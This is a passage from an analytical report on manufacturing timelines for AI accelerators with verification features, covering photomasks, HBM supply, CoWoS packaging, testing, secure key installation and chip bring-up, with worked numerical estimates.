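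By contrast, a program that hasn't begun its layout could design for Rapidus from the start, or pay a second team to prepare a Rapidus version alongside the TSMC one. If the first chips had faults, the program would save the 45 days again on every respin that needed a full trip through the fab.

A fast fab is therefore best suited to making working samples, which need only a few small lots. Rapidus can't make samples of a high-performance accelerator in late 2026, since the design kit is more than a year away and its memory cells reportedly don't work reliably. From about 2028 it might be the quickest source of samples, if it solves those problems and comes close to its 15-day target. A program that needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators before then would have to rely on TSMC or another established foundry.

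## Making the photomasks

A fab can't print a layer of a new chip without the mask for that layer. An advanced mask takes about 11 or 12 days to make, and a design needs around 80 of them. Masks don't have to add months to the schedule, because mask shops work on many at once and the fab can start on the wafers before the set is complete. But the fab has to wait for the first mask, and the faster it processes the wafers, the sooner it needs the rest.

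### From design data to a finished mask

Mask-making starts with computation, because a mask that exactly copied the design would print badly on the wafer. At such small sizes, corners come out rounded, lines too short, and neighboring shapes distort each other. Software for optical proximity correction simulates the printing and changes the mask pattern to compensate. It also adds shapes too small to print, which make the shapes beside them print more reliably. A more thorough method, inverse lithography, works backward from the desired wafer pattern to the mask that would best produce it. The shapes on these masks tend to have curved outlines.

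More software then translates the corrected pattern into instructions for the machine that writes it onto the mask. In 2017 this data preparation took more than 21 hours per mask for 7nm to 10nm processes, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017). Semiconductor Digest's *EUV leads the next generation litho race* reports that the densest masks needed an average of 0.94 terabytes of data.

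An electron beam writes the pattern into resist, a sensitive film on a blank plate. According to Sean's *Photomask, Explained (2026)*, the pattern is four times as wide and as tall on the mask as on the chip, and the lithography machine shrinks it. The largest area the machine can print at once is 26 by 33 millimeters, so its pattern takes up 104 by 132 millimeters of the mask.

Photronics' *Form 10-K*, the annual report of a large independent mask maker, describes the remaining steps. The shop develops the resist and etches the pattern into the plate. It inspects the mask against the design data, repairs any defects and cleans it. The shop then fits a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the pattern, if the mask needs one. After a final inspection, it ships the mask to the fab.

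Inspection and repair matter more for accelerators than for most chips. If a mask holds ten copies of a small chip, a defect in one copy ruins a tenth of the dies. A mask for a die the size of Jalapeño's has room for only one copy, so one serious defect can ruin every die on every wafer printed with it.

### How EUV masks differ

A conventional, or optical, mask lets light through the quartz wherever the pattern leaves it clear. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror with light-absorbing material on top. The blank plate already carries this mirror, made of many thin layers, and a flaw in it can show up on every wafer.

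Few companies make these blanks. Naoya Hayashi of the Japanese mask maker Dai Nippon Printing says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Mask Writers Are A Game Changer* that materials for EUV masks can take longer to arrive. A crash program can avoid that delay by stocking blanks before tape-out, since the blanks don't depend on the design. Hayashi adds that the shop has to clean both sides of an EUV mask and measure how well it reflects.

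Inspecting a mask with EUV light is the most direct way to find defects that will print, but many shops have had to use other methods. Specialists surveyed in 2023 estimated that shops inspected 30% of EUV masks with EUV light, and they predicted that the share would rise to 63% by 2026 (Semiconductor Digest, 2023).

Fabs have been slow to adopt pellicles for EUV masks because pellicles absorb some of the light, which slows down very expensive lithography machines. Without a pellicle, an EUV mask wears out sooner than an optical mask that has one. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025) that fabs need several copies of an EUV mask, partly because of this short life and partly because they have to take masks out of use for cleaning and requalification. A program that needs only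 samples may manage with one good copy of each mask.

TMCnet (2020) reports a survey in which 91% of EUV masks came out usable. TSMC's first 3nm process has about 25 EUV layers. If each mask independently has a 91% chance of success, the chance that all 25 succeed at the first attempt is 0.91^25, or about 9%. Making two of each from the start raises the chance of getting at least one good copy of every mask to about 82%. Yields may have improved since 2020, but an urgent program should still order duplicates, since the fab will need them for volume production anyway.

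### Faster writing and faster corrections

Older mask writers shape an electron beam into small rectangles and print them one at a time, so complicated patterns take longer. Curved shapes are especially slow because the machine builds them from many tiny rectangles. In 2016 the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication introduced a writer that splits the beam into 262,144 smaller beams and switches each on and off as they sweep across the mask. Its writing time hardly depends on the pattern. Elmar Platzgummer of IMS told LaPedus (2016) that it took 10 hours per mask, compared with perhaps 30 for an older machine.

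Ten years later, a mask still takes about 10 hours to write. Multi-beam writers averaged 12.14 hours in the 2020 survey. *Recent progress of multi-beam mask writer MBM-3000* (Aibara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) reports 10.5 hours for the 2nm machine from NuFlare, IMS's Japanese competitor. The machines have become much faster, but finer patterns need a less sensitive resist, which takes a larger dose of electrons to expose.

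The speed gap between new and older mask writers is now much wider. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) reports that IMS's latest writer, which has 590,000 beams, is more than ten times as fast as an older machine on EUV masks for 2nm chips. IMS sells the new writers, but the claim is plausible for such dense patterns. A mask that takes the new machine 10 hours would take the old one more than four days.

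Corrections have also become faster, at least for a given pattern. Nvidia estimates that correcting a typical mask set could take 30 million or more hours of processor time. At 30 million hours, 40,000 ordinary computers would need 750 hours, or about a month, if each counts as one processor. Nvidia says 350 systems with its H100 GPUs can do the same work, though it gives the number as 500 on its product page. It also claims there that masks that once took two weeks can be processed overnight. Nvidia has an interest in these figures, but TSMC has adopted Nvidia's software, and TSMC's chief executive credited it with shortening cycle time.

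Much of this gain has gone into more demanding corrections. Synopsys (2026), which sells correction software, says correction time still grows exponentially from one process generation to the next. AI chips add to this time because they fill the whole printable area.

A crash program can shorten this delay more easily than most, because software can correct different layers, and different parts of a layer, at the same time. With ten times as many GPU systems, the month of work in Nvidia's example would take about three days. The program can also correct the first layers before the others. An average layer needs 375,000 of the 30 million hours, which the original 40,000 computers could finish in under 10 hours. A difficult layer might take several times as long, but the first mask shouldn't have to wait a month for its corrections.

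### How long the first mask takes

The eBeam Initiative, an industry group for electron-beam technology, has surveyed mask makers about their turnaround time, the time to produce and ship a mask. The average was 7.28 days for 28nm masks, according to figures Semiconductor Engineering published in 2017. It rose to 12.82 days at 16nm and 20nm, possibly because of multiple patterning, then fell to 8.67 days at 14nm. The survey's forecast for 10nm and 7nm was 9.52 days.

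That forecast was too low. The next survey found an average of nearly 12 days for these masks, and the 2019 survey found 11 (Semiconductor Engineering). EUV masks probably take longer. In 2022, 70% of the specialists surveyed predicted that EUV masks would still take longer in 2024 than the most advanced optical masks took in 2022 (Semiconductor Digest, 2022).

Data preparation takes 21 hours and writing takes 10.5 hours, which together make 1.3 days, or a little over a tenth of this time. The other ten days or so go to etching, inspection, repair, cleaning and waiting. Much of that must be waiting, at least for simpler masks, because Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first several masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the data. It usually ships masks one day to three weeks after the order, but its backlog for some products can reach two or three months. A program without priority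 could therefore spend longer in the queue for masks than a hot lot spends in the fab.

If the steps after writing take three to five days without waiting, a leading-edge shop could finish the first mask four to six days after it receives the corrected data. If the corrections take another day or two, the fab could print the first layer about five to eight days after tape-out. This rough estimate assumes that the first mask passes inspection. If it fails, the shop can reuse the corrected data but has to write and inspect a new mask, which would take most of another week.

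### Eighty masks and a few writers

The first mask depends mainly on how quickly a shop can work, but the complete set also depends on how many machines it has. An average set had 76 masks for processes from 7nm up to 11nm in the 2017 survey, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. If a set has 80 masks and each takes 10 hours to write, the total is:

80 × 10 = 800 writer-hours

That is 33 days on one machine, or about four days on eight. At the older rate of 30 hours per mask, writing the set would take 100 days on one machine or 12.5 on eight. These times don't include inspection and repair, but the shop can inspect one mask while it writes the next if it has enough inspection machines. An accelerator with a separate input/output die, like Jalapeño, needs a second mask set for that die.

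Eight multi-beam writers would be a lot for one customer, since IMS had about 50 in use worldwide before 2025, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*. Multi-beam writers are practically essential for EUV masks, but older machines can still write many of the simpler optical ones, so a program doesn't need to write every mask on a multi-beam writer. Writing 25 EUV masks at 10 hours each takes about 10 days on one multi-beam writer and a little over five on two.

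Chipmakers' own shops make most EUV masks, so a crash program at TSMC would depend on TSMC's shop for those. Outside suppliers can make some of the others. Memory makers short of mask capacity are now ordering more of their conventional masks from independent companies while still making EUV masks in-house, according to *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* (Wang, 2026). A crash program could divide its mask set in the same way. It would have to use suppliers that the foundry has already approved, because Photronics, an independent mask maker, generally goes through a qualification process with each new customer. It would also have to trust another company with part of its design, which rival states might not accept for a chip meant to catch cheating.

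### Why the wafers can start first

A mask shop can deliver the set in stages, since the fab builds the upper wiring weeks after the transistors. Photronics' 24-hour deadlines for the first several layers suggest this is normal.

Suppose the fab prints the first layer on day 0 and takes p days per layer. It then needs mask number n on day:

(n − 1) × p

At ordinary speeds of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, the fortieth mask is needed between day 39 and day 59. For a hot lot, which takes 0.4 to 0.8 days per layer, it is needed between day 16 and day 31.

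Now suppose the shop delivers a set of 80 masks at one per day, starting on day 0. Mask n arrives on day n − 1, so a lot that takes p days per layer, where p is less than 1, has to wait for every mask after the first. By the time the last mask arrives, the lot has lost 79 × (1 − p) days. The table shows the results.

| Speed of the lot | Days per layer | Masks needed per day | Day the fab needs mask 40 | Day the fab needs mask 80 | Days lost at one mask per day |
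|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, slower | 1.5 | 0.7 | 59 | 119 | 0 |
| Ordinary, faster | 1 | 1 | 39 | 79 | 0 |
| Hot lot, slower | 0.8 | 1.3 | 31 | 63 | 16 |
| Hot lot, faster | 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 32 | 47 |
| Rapidus's 15-day target | 0.19 | 5.3 | 7 | 15 | 64 |

At one mask per day, every lot in the last three rows reaches its final layer on day 79, the same day as an ordinary lot at one day per layer. A program that bought priority in the fab but not in the mask shop would therefore gain no time.

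A few mask writers are enough to prevent this. One writer dedicated to the program produces 2.4 masks a day at 10 hours each, which is almost enough for the faster hot lot. At 12 hours each, it produces two a day, which would delay that lot by about eight days. Two writers would be enough for any hot lot at TSMC, and three would be enough for Rapidus's target.

Real lots need masks at a less even rate. The transistors and the lowest wiring have the finest patterns, so most of the EUV masks are for the first half or so of the process. The shop therefore has to finish its hardest masks early, and a failed EUV mask is likely to delay the lot. The upper wiring has larger features and simpler masks, and the shop has weeks to make them. Building up a small stock of finished masks before the first wafers start would help, but waiting for the complete set would add 33 days with one writer, or about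 four with eight.

### What masks and priority cost

Foundries don't publish prices for mask sets, but a remark in jms_embedded's thread allows a rough estimate for 5nm. The customer who paid for TSMC's top priority put the price at $250,000 a day, and said the service added less than 20% to the cost of the masks and less than 5% to the total one-off cost of the chip. If the customer paid that price for each of the ten days saved, the service cost $2.5 million. The mask set must then have cost more than $12.5 million, and the total one-off cost must have been more than $50 million.

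Levinson estimates that an EUV mask costs about six times as much as an optical one. Perhaps 14 of the 81 masks for TSMC's 5nm process are EUV masks. If the full set costs $12.5 million, an optical mask would cost about $83,000 and an EUV mask about $500,000. At the same prices, the 25 EUV masks for TSMC's first 3nm process would alone cost as much as the entire 5nm set. These are minimum figures, and they depend on one anonymous customer's recollection.

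A duplicate $12.5 million mask set would be cheap for a crash program. Spread over a million accelerators, it would cost $12.50 each, compared with about $1,100 each for doubling the price of the wafers. A program that needs only a few hundred samples would pay far more per chip for masks, but the set would still be a small price for avoiding a delay of several days.

The time that priority saves in the mask shop is less clear. The customer suspected that even TSMC's cheaper levels of priority speed up the masks, but didn't know how much of the ten days saved came from the mask shop and how much from the fab. Another contributor said that jumping the queue for a mask writer should be expensive, because each mask occupies the machine for half a day, while many fab tools need only half an hour for a lot. On the estimates above, priority could cut the time for the first mask from about 12 days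 to between four and six, which would account for most of the ten days saved.

### Errors found after writing

Some errors are found only after the shop has written the mask. In the 2017 survey, data preparation mistakes were the most common reason customers returned masks, accounting for 28% of returns. A replacement costs as much as the original, between $83,000 and $500,000 by the estimate above, but the time lost depends on when the fab needs the mask.

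Suppose engineers find an error in the mask for layer 60 on day 10, and the lot is moving at 0.8 days per layer. The fab needs that mask on day 47, so the shop has 37 days to replace it, and even an ordinary turnaround of 12 days causes no delay. If the error is instead in the mask for layer 15, the fab needs the replacement on day 11, and the lot waits for almost the entire turnaround.

A mask error costs far more if engineers find it only after the fab has used the mask. If they notice it before etching, the fab can reprint the layer with a new mask, but after etching the wafers are usually scrap. If a bad mask at layer 20 goes unnoticed until the lot reaches layer 60, a replacement lot needs about 47 days to reach the same layer. At $250,000 a day, the price the customer paid to save time, those 47 days would be worth nearly $12 million, about as much as the whole mask set.

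## Memory, packaging and test

A leading-edge fab can finish a hot lot of logic wafers in five to nine weeks. Turning the wafers into accelerators takes far fewer steps than making them, but it requires parts from several other production lines. The slowest of these parts is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes more than six months from bare wafer to finished stack. Unless a program secures its HBM before tape-out, the finished logic wafers will have to wait for it.

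### From wafer to package

Wafer test comes first, and it must be thorough for an accelerator because a bad part is hard to remove from a finished package. Suppose a package contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and each of these ten parts has a 1% chance of a fault that earlier tests missed. All ten parts work in 0.99^10, or about 90%, of packages. Most of the remaining packages have a single bad part, and the other nine parts are lost with it.

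If a large die needs five minutes on a tester, a wafer with 60 dies takes five hours and a lot of 25 wafers takes more than five days. Five testers could finish the lot in about a day. A team that needs only samples can test one or two wafers and send those dies ahead.

The dies also need tiny solder-tipped contacts. The packaging plant then grinds the wafer thinner and cuts it up. In CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", the dies go onto an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe the steps for the version with a silicon interposer:

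1. A machine places the logic dies and HBM stacks on a wafer of interposers, and an oven melts the solder to join them.
2. The plant cleans the wafer, fills the gaps under the dies with resin (the underfill) and bakes it again.
3. It covers the dies with more resin, called molding, and polishes the surface flat.
4. It turns the wafer over and grinds the interposers down to about a tenth of a millimeter, which exposes copper connections that run through the silicon.
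5. It adds larger solder bumps to the back, cuts the wafer apart and mounts each piece on a substrate, the small circuit board at the bottom of the package.

Packaging usually takes weeks, but the work itself adds up to days, since placing a die takes seconds and baking resin takes hours. Most of the time must therefore be spent waiting. TSMC doesn't publish times for the individual steps.

Large packages no longer fail often. A TSMC vice president said in May 2026 that more than 98% of the company's newest large CoWoS packages were usable (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Even so, losing 2% of a million packages with eight HBM stacks each would waste 160,000 stacks.

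### Versions of CoWoS and Intel's EMIB

TSMC's *CoWoS* describes three versions of the packaging method, which differ in what connects the dies. Intel's competing method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate and places the dies directly on top, without an interposer.

| Version | What connects the dies | Where the connecting part comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon under all the dies | A fab |
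| CoWoS-R | Layers of copper and polymer | A packaging plant |
| CoWoS-L | Small silicon bridges inside a molded layer with copper wiring | A fab for the bridges, a packaging plant for the rest |
| EMIB | Small silicon bridges inside the substrate | A fab for the bridges, a substrate maker or packaging plant for the rest |

The size of the accelerator limits the choice. A CoWoS-S interposer can measure up to about 2,700 square millimeters, or 3.3 times the reticle size, which is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC recommends the other two versions of CoWoS for anything bigger. TrendForce reports that, according to Intel, the newest version of EMIB, EMIB-T, already supports packages larger than six reticles and will support more than eight by the end of 2026.

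CoWoS-L could save an urgent program some work, because TSMC can use the same bridge design in several products. EMIB avoids the interposer wafer and its processing steps, but it makes the substrate harder to make. A program can't easily switch between the two after tape-out, because the contacts on the logic die have to match the bridges or interposer below. To keep both options open, a program has to plan for both during design.

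### HBM takes longer than the logic

Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM, and they do most of the work in their own fabs. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) describes the process. Partway through wafer processing, the maker etches deep holes into each memory die and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power through the stack. After completing the wiring above the vias, the maker attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back of the wafer and adds contacts there. It then removes the carrier, stacks the dies on a base die, which controls communication with the processor, and encases the stack in molding compound.

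A stack of HBM4, the newest generation in production, can be at most 775 micrometers high, so each memory die in a 16-layer stack has to be only 20 to 25 micrometers thick. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of the stacks work.

The bonding method also affects the time. Samsung and Micron have pressed each layer into place at over 300°C before adding the next. SK hynix's original method stacks all the layers and then melts all the joints in one step, which Hsu describes as faster. For taller stacks, SK hynix adds a gentler press at each layer.

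Making HBM took over six months from wafer start to final packaging in 2024, according to a TrendForce estimate relayed by TweakTown. That was one and a half to two months longer than DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. HBM4 may well take longer. In *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026), Praveen Vaidyanathan explained that each generation is more complex to make and has a longer cycle time.

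The table shows when memory production must start for the stacks to be ready at the same time as the logic wafers. It assumes 180 days for HBM and uses the earlier estimates for masks and wafers. It leaves out the few days needed to test and cut the logic wafers.

| Speed of the logic wafers | Days from tape-out to finished wafers | Latest start for HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Hot lot, faster | 5 + 35 = 40 | 140 days before tape-out |
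| Hot lot, slower | 8 + 65 = 73 | 107 days before tape-out |
| Ordinary, faster | 12 + 90 = 102 | 78 days before tape-out |
| Ordinary, slower | 12 + 150 = 162 | 18 days before tape-out |

A program that speeds up its logic wafers has to start the memory earlier. If it ordered new HBM only at tape-out, the finished logic dies would sit in storage for 107 to 140 days, and paying for priority in the fab would have gained it nothing. Memory makers could expedite wafers too, but even if that halved the six months they need, the stacks would arrive 17 to 50 days after the logic.

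### Taking memory from another product

A program that hasn't ordered HBM early can use stacks that a maker has already produced for another customer. *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026) relays a report that SK hynix began mass shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June 2026. Samples require a small number of stacks. A lot of 25 logic wafers might yield 450 accelerators, which would need 3,600 stacks.

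This works only if the accelerator can use the same memory. Its design has to match the generation, height and speed of the stacks, and the stacks must have a standard base die. Hsu describes custom HBM, in which the base die contains circuits for one customer's processor. Those stacks would be of little use to anyone else. An urgent program should therefore choose a standard part that is already in volume production.

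Choosing a newer memory part could add many months to the schedule. SK hynix sent customers samples of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in August 2023 and began mass production seven months later, in March 2024. In *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples, testing will take longer than HBM3E*, TweakTown expected HBM4 to need even longer, partly because it has twice as many data connections.

Taking memory from other products to supply large numbers of accelerators means stopping much of those products' production. A million accelerators with eight 12-layer stacks each need 96 million memory dies. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* gives a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter for SK hynix's HBM3, so a 16-gigabit die covers about 100 square millimeters. A wafer has the area for about 700. Even with no losses, the program would need 137,000 memory wafers, more than twice the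 55,600 logic wafers estimated earlier.

Memory makers also cannot quickly turn ordinary memory lines into HBM lines. SemiAnalysis identifies the tools for through-silicon vias as the main obstacle. The base dies also compete for capacity. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its 4nm logic process, and SK hynix buys them from TSMC. Gerke reports in *Samsung* that Samsung has reserved more than half of its 4nm capacity for HBM4.

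Buyers were already negotiating 2027 supplies of HBM4 in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. But ordinary server memory has become so expensive that a wafer of it has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM since early 2026. TrendForce expects memory makers to adjust their production accordingly. A government could probably persuade them to favor HBM by paying more, but it would still have to wait for new wafers to go through the whole manufacturing process.

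### Interposers and substrates

A silicon interposer is much simpler than a logic die. Patel and colleagues explain that it contains only wiring and vertical connections through the silicon, with no transistors. If it has ten patterned layers and each takes 1 to 1.5 days, it spends 10 to 15 days in the fab. Even with another 12 days for its first mask, it would be ready before the fastest hot lot of logic if the program releases the interposer design by tape-out.

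Outside packaging companies can attach dies in much the same way as TSMC, but Patel and colleagues note that these companies have to buy the interposers from a foundry such as UMC. A program that moves its packaging away from TSMC would therefore need to book capacity at that foundry too.

Substrates are a greater concern. They consist of many layers of copper and an insulating film called ABF, and each package design needs its own substrate. Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026) reports that Jun He, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC, warned in August 2026 that the ABF substrate shortage might be second only to the memory shortage over the next few years.

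The substrate's wiring depends on the size of the dies and the position of their contacts, not on every circuit inside them. Designers can fix those positions before tape-out and order substrates while they finish checking the logic. If substrates took 12 weeks, for example, a program whose logic wafers arrive 40 days after tape-out would have to order them at least 44 days before tape-out. If a late change moved the contacts, the program would have to scrap the substrates, but that would cost far less than scrapping memory or logic.

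### Why priority saves less time here

An urgent order can skip far fewer queues in packaging than in the fab, and the packaging plant can't finish an accelerator until every part has arrived. Suppose a package needs a compute die, an input/output die, memory, an interposer and a substrate, and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time. If those chances are independent, there is only a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five arrive on time. Holding spare parts in stock usually helps the schedule more than rushing one of them.

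Priority is also common among customers competing for these lines. In August 2024 DIGITIMES reported, citing industry sources, that most orders in a surge involving CoWoS required super hot runs. With so many urgent orders, priority gives each customer little advantage.

Transport can add days if the fab and the packaging plant are on different continents. TSMC has arranged for the packaging company Amkor to package chips in Arizona, near TSMC's fab there. The companies expect this to shorten the overall cycle time, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. A program with a few boxes of wafers can send them on the next flight, so getting a place on the packaging line matters more than distance.

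### Packaging capacity in 2026

Those places were scarce throughout 2026. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June TSMC's C.C. Wei said supply restrictions "are everywhere" and named packaging and testing among the things the AI industry needs. When an analyst asked him in July about competition from EMIB-T, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed the alternative. TSMC makes most of its money from wafers, so it benefits if another company packages chips that TSMC can't.

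The gap has probably narrowed since then, but it hasn't closed. In August Jun He said that TSMC had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and was catching up with demand. But in September Chen said that CoWoS was still in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of TSMC's packaging resources. In October TSMC was considering a price increase of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though the company hasn't confirmed this.

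The latest report, from November 23, is DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full and TSMC was giving AI accelerators priority, so makers of server processors were moving to similar services at ASE, SPIL and Amkor. Because accelerators already come first, a verification program would mostly have to displace other accelerators, so this shift gives it limited help.

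CoWoS capacity is usually given in interposer wafers per month. TrendForce's *TSMC Says CoWoS Offers Industry’s Largest Packaging Amid Intel EMIB Rivalry* (2026) relayed a forecast of 115,000 to 140,000. For 2027, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000. Only about 16 of the largest CoWoS-S interposers fit on a round wafer, though it has enough area for 26. About 10 fit for a package of 5.5 reticles, the size TSMC began to mass-produce in 2026. The table shows how long a million accelerators would take if the program got a tenth of the capacity.

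| Package size | Accelerators per CoWoS wafer | CoWoS wafers for one million | Months at a tenth of 115,000–140,000 | Months at a tenth of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 16 | 62,500 | 4.5–5.4 | 3.1 |
| 5.5 reticles | 10 | 100,000 | 7.1–8.7 | 5.0 |

By the earlier estimate, a tenth of TSMC's 3nm capacity could start the logic wafers for a million accelerators in 3.2 to 3.5 months. At the lower packaging capacity, a tenth of CoWoS would take longer than that to package them, so finished logic dies would have to wait for packaging. A program therefore has to negotiate for wafer and packaging capacity together.

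Building more packaging lines is slow because the tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, Chen reports, and the plant then has to install and qualify them. New lines would come too late for samples, but they could help with volume production if the program ordered the tools well before tape-out. Expanding packaging costs much less than expanding wafer fabrication. TSMC has set aside only 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget for packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items combined.

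### Which tests can be cut

A finished package normally goes through several kinds of test. Final test checks its circuits and connections, usually at more than one temperature. Burn-in runs the package at high temperature and raised voltage for hours, so that weak parts fail in the factory. System test runs real software on the package in a board like the one in the data center.

For samples, a program can skip burn-in, test at only one temperature, and leave the chips unsorted by speed. If a few samples die early, engineers can use others. But the program should keep wafer test and a basic check of the finished package. Without them, engineers who see a wrong result can't tell whether it comes from the design or from one bad solder joint, and finding out could take longer than the tests would have.

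Skipping burn-in is riskier in volume production. If 1% of accelerators failed in their first 90 days without it, a group of 10,000 training one model would have 100 failures, more than one a day, and each could interrupt the whole job. A failure in a verification circuit might be worse, since an inspector could mistake it for tampering.

Burn-in needs a lot of equipment. If each of a million accelerators needs 24 hours and all of them must be finished in 60 days, 16,700 have to be tested at once. At 700 watts each, as for OpenAI's Jalapeño, they would draw about 12 megawatts. A six-hour burn-in would need a quarter of the equipment and power. A sensible compromise is to burn in the first few thousand fully, record when the weak ones fail, and shorten the test for the rest if nearly all the failures come early.

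Qualification separately tests a sample of chips for weaknesses in the design and materials. A typical operating-life test runs 77 chips from each of three lots at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the true failure rate under these conditions were 1%, the chance of no failures among the 231 chips would be 0.99^231, or about 10%. A test with no failures is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

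The heat compresses months of use into weeks. The usual formula for the speed-up is:

speed-up = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the energy barrier of the process that causes the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. With a common value of 0.7 electronvolts for E, 1,000 hours at 125°C age a chip as much as about 9,800 hours (13 months) at 85°C. If the memory in the package can tolerate only 105°C, a 1,000-hour test covers only four and a half months at 85°C.

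A crash program can start volume production while the qualification test runs, and hold back or replace the accelerators if the test finds a problem. This risks money but avoids a six-week delay. If the program skips qualification altogether, it may discover a weak joint or material only after every data center has it. Other qualification tests repeatedly heat and cool packages, which matters for large ones because silicon and substrate expand by different amounts.

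### Installing secret keys

Verification circuits may need a step that ordinary chips don't. To prove its identity to an inspector, each accelerator needs a secret key that no other chip has. The factory can generate the key in a secure computer and write it into tiny fuses on the die, but anyone who controls that computer could copy the key. A safer method is for the chip to generate its own key and release only the matching public key, which the manufacturer signs and records.

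At ten seconds per chip, one station could perform the operation on a million accelerators in 116 days, and ten stations could do it in 12. The preparation is harder, because states that distrust each other would have to agree on who may enter the room, who signs the keys and how to detect a copied key. If they wait until the first packages arrive to discuss this, reaching agreement could easily take longer than packaging. They could instead settle these questions, and rehearse on older chips, while the wafers are in the fab.

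Test engineers need access to a chip's internal signals, but an attacker could use the same access to read or replace a key. The factory therefore has to close this access permanently before the accelerator ships, which makes later faults harder to diagnose. Samples can carry temporary keys and keep this access open for study, as long as nobody later accepts them as trusted hardware. If the design includes a tamper-resistant enclosure, the factory has to fit it after the tests that need physical access, then test the accelerator again.

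### Ordinary and expedited times

The estimates below are rough and cover the work described above for a small batch with every part on hand. They are not manufacturers' figures, and they exclude burn-in and qualification.

| Work | Days without waiting |
|---|---|
| Wafer test | 0.5–2 |
| Contacts, thinning and dicing | 1–3 |
| Attachment to the interposer, underfill, molding and grinding | 2–4 |
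| Mounting on the substrate and finishing | 1–3 |
| Final test, system test and keys | 1–3 |
| Total | 5.5–15 |

At ordinary priority, the whole stage probably takes six to ten weeks. The Semiconductor Industry Association put assembly, packaging and test at up to six weeks for chips in general, and an accelerator has more parts and steps than most chips. Six weeks is about three to eight times the total in the table, so waiting takes up at least as large a share of the time here as in the fab.

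With top priority, samples might take ten days to three weeks. This allows for some waiting and a failed step or two, and assumes that the memory, interposers and substrates are ready when the logic wafers arrive. Three to five weeks is more realistic for the first expedited volume batch, because volume batches are larger and each accelerator needs burn-in. Later batches would follow as fast as the packaging lines and memory supply allow. A million accelerators would take several months on a tenth of TSMC's capacity.

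## From first chips to usable accelerators

Samples that pass their factory tests can still have a faulty design. Bring-up shows whether they do, and a serious fault means a respin.

### From power-on to servers

Bring-up starts with one accelerator on a test board. Engineers raise each supply voltage slowly and limit the current so that a short circuit doesn't burn the chip. They then check the clocks, the circuits that turn a slow, steady signal from the board into the billions of ticks per second that pace everything else. They read an identification number through a debug port, a simple connection that works even if most of the chip doesn't. If the number is correct, the power, a clock and at least a little logic are working.

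The memory links are harder. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, so an accelerator with eight stacks has more than 16,000. Signals arrive at slightly different times on each connection, so each needs its own read timing. Engineers find it by writing known patterns into the memory, reading them back and adjusting the timing until the errors stop.

Engineers next load the firmware and the driver, the program through which a host computer controls the accelerator. The first test programs may only add two lists of numbers. Engineers compare the results with a simulator's, then run parts of an AI model and finally a whole one. They also vary the voltage, clock speed and temperature to find where errors begin. A chip can give correct answers and still be too slow, for example because two of its parts keep competing for the same memory.

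Engineers also have to check that a verification accelerator correctly reports which software it is running, rejects forged firmware and counts computation accurately. Outside teams should then attack the chip, for instance by disturbing its supply voltage while it checks a signature.

The last trials take place in servers, where many accelerators share power, cooling and a network. Some faults are so rare that only long runs on many chips reveal them. If errors occur at random and a test finds none, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the total running time. For example, if 100 samples run for ten days without an error, they accumulate 1,000 accelerator-days, so the rate is probably below 0.003 errors per accelerator per day. But a data center with 10,000 accelerators could still have up to 30 errors a day. Ruling out more than one a day would take 30,000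 accelerator-days, which is 300 days with 100 samples or ten days with 3,000. An urgent program should therefore package far more samples than its engineers can use on the bench.

With a sound design, a well-prepared team might run its first programs within days and a full AI model within two to four weeks. Server trials might take another one to three months. These are rough estimates because chip companies seldom publish bring-up schedules.

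### What emulators can do in advance

Besides simulators, engineers can use an emulator, a much faster machine full of reprogrammable chips that they configure to behave like the new design. Siemens (2026), which sells emulators, announced that Nvidia had used one to run large workloads before the first chips arrived, and had captured trillions of clock cycles in days.

An accelerator running at 2 billion cycles per second completes a trillion cycles in 500 seconds. An emulator that takes a day to do the same is about 170 times slower. That is fast enough to start the firmware, test the driver and run parts of an AI model, but too slow to imitate months of work in a data center.

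While the wafers are in the fab, engineers can write the test programs, work out the correct results and build the test boards. They can also plant faults in the emulated design to see whether the tests detect them. Inspectors from the parties to an agreement can practice on the emulator too.

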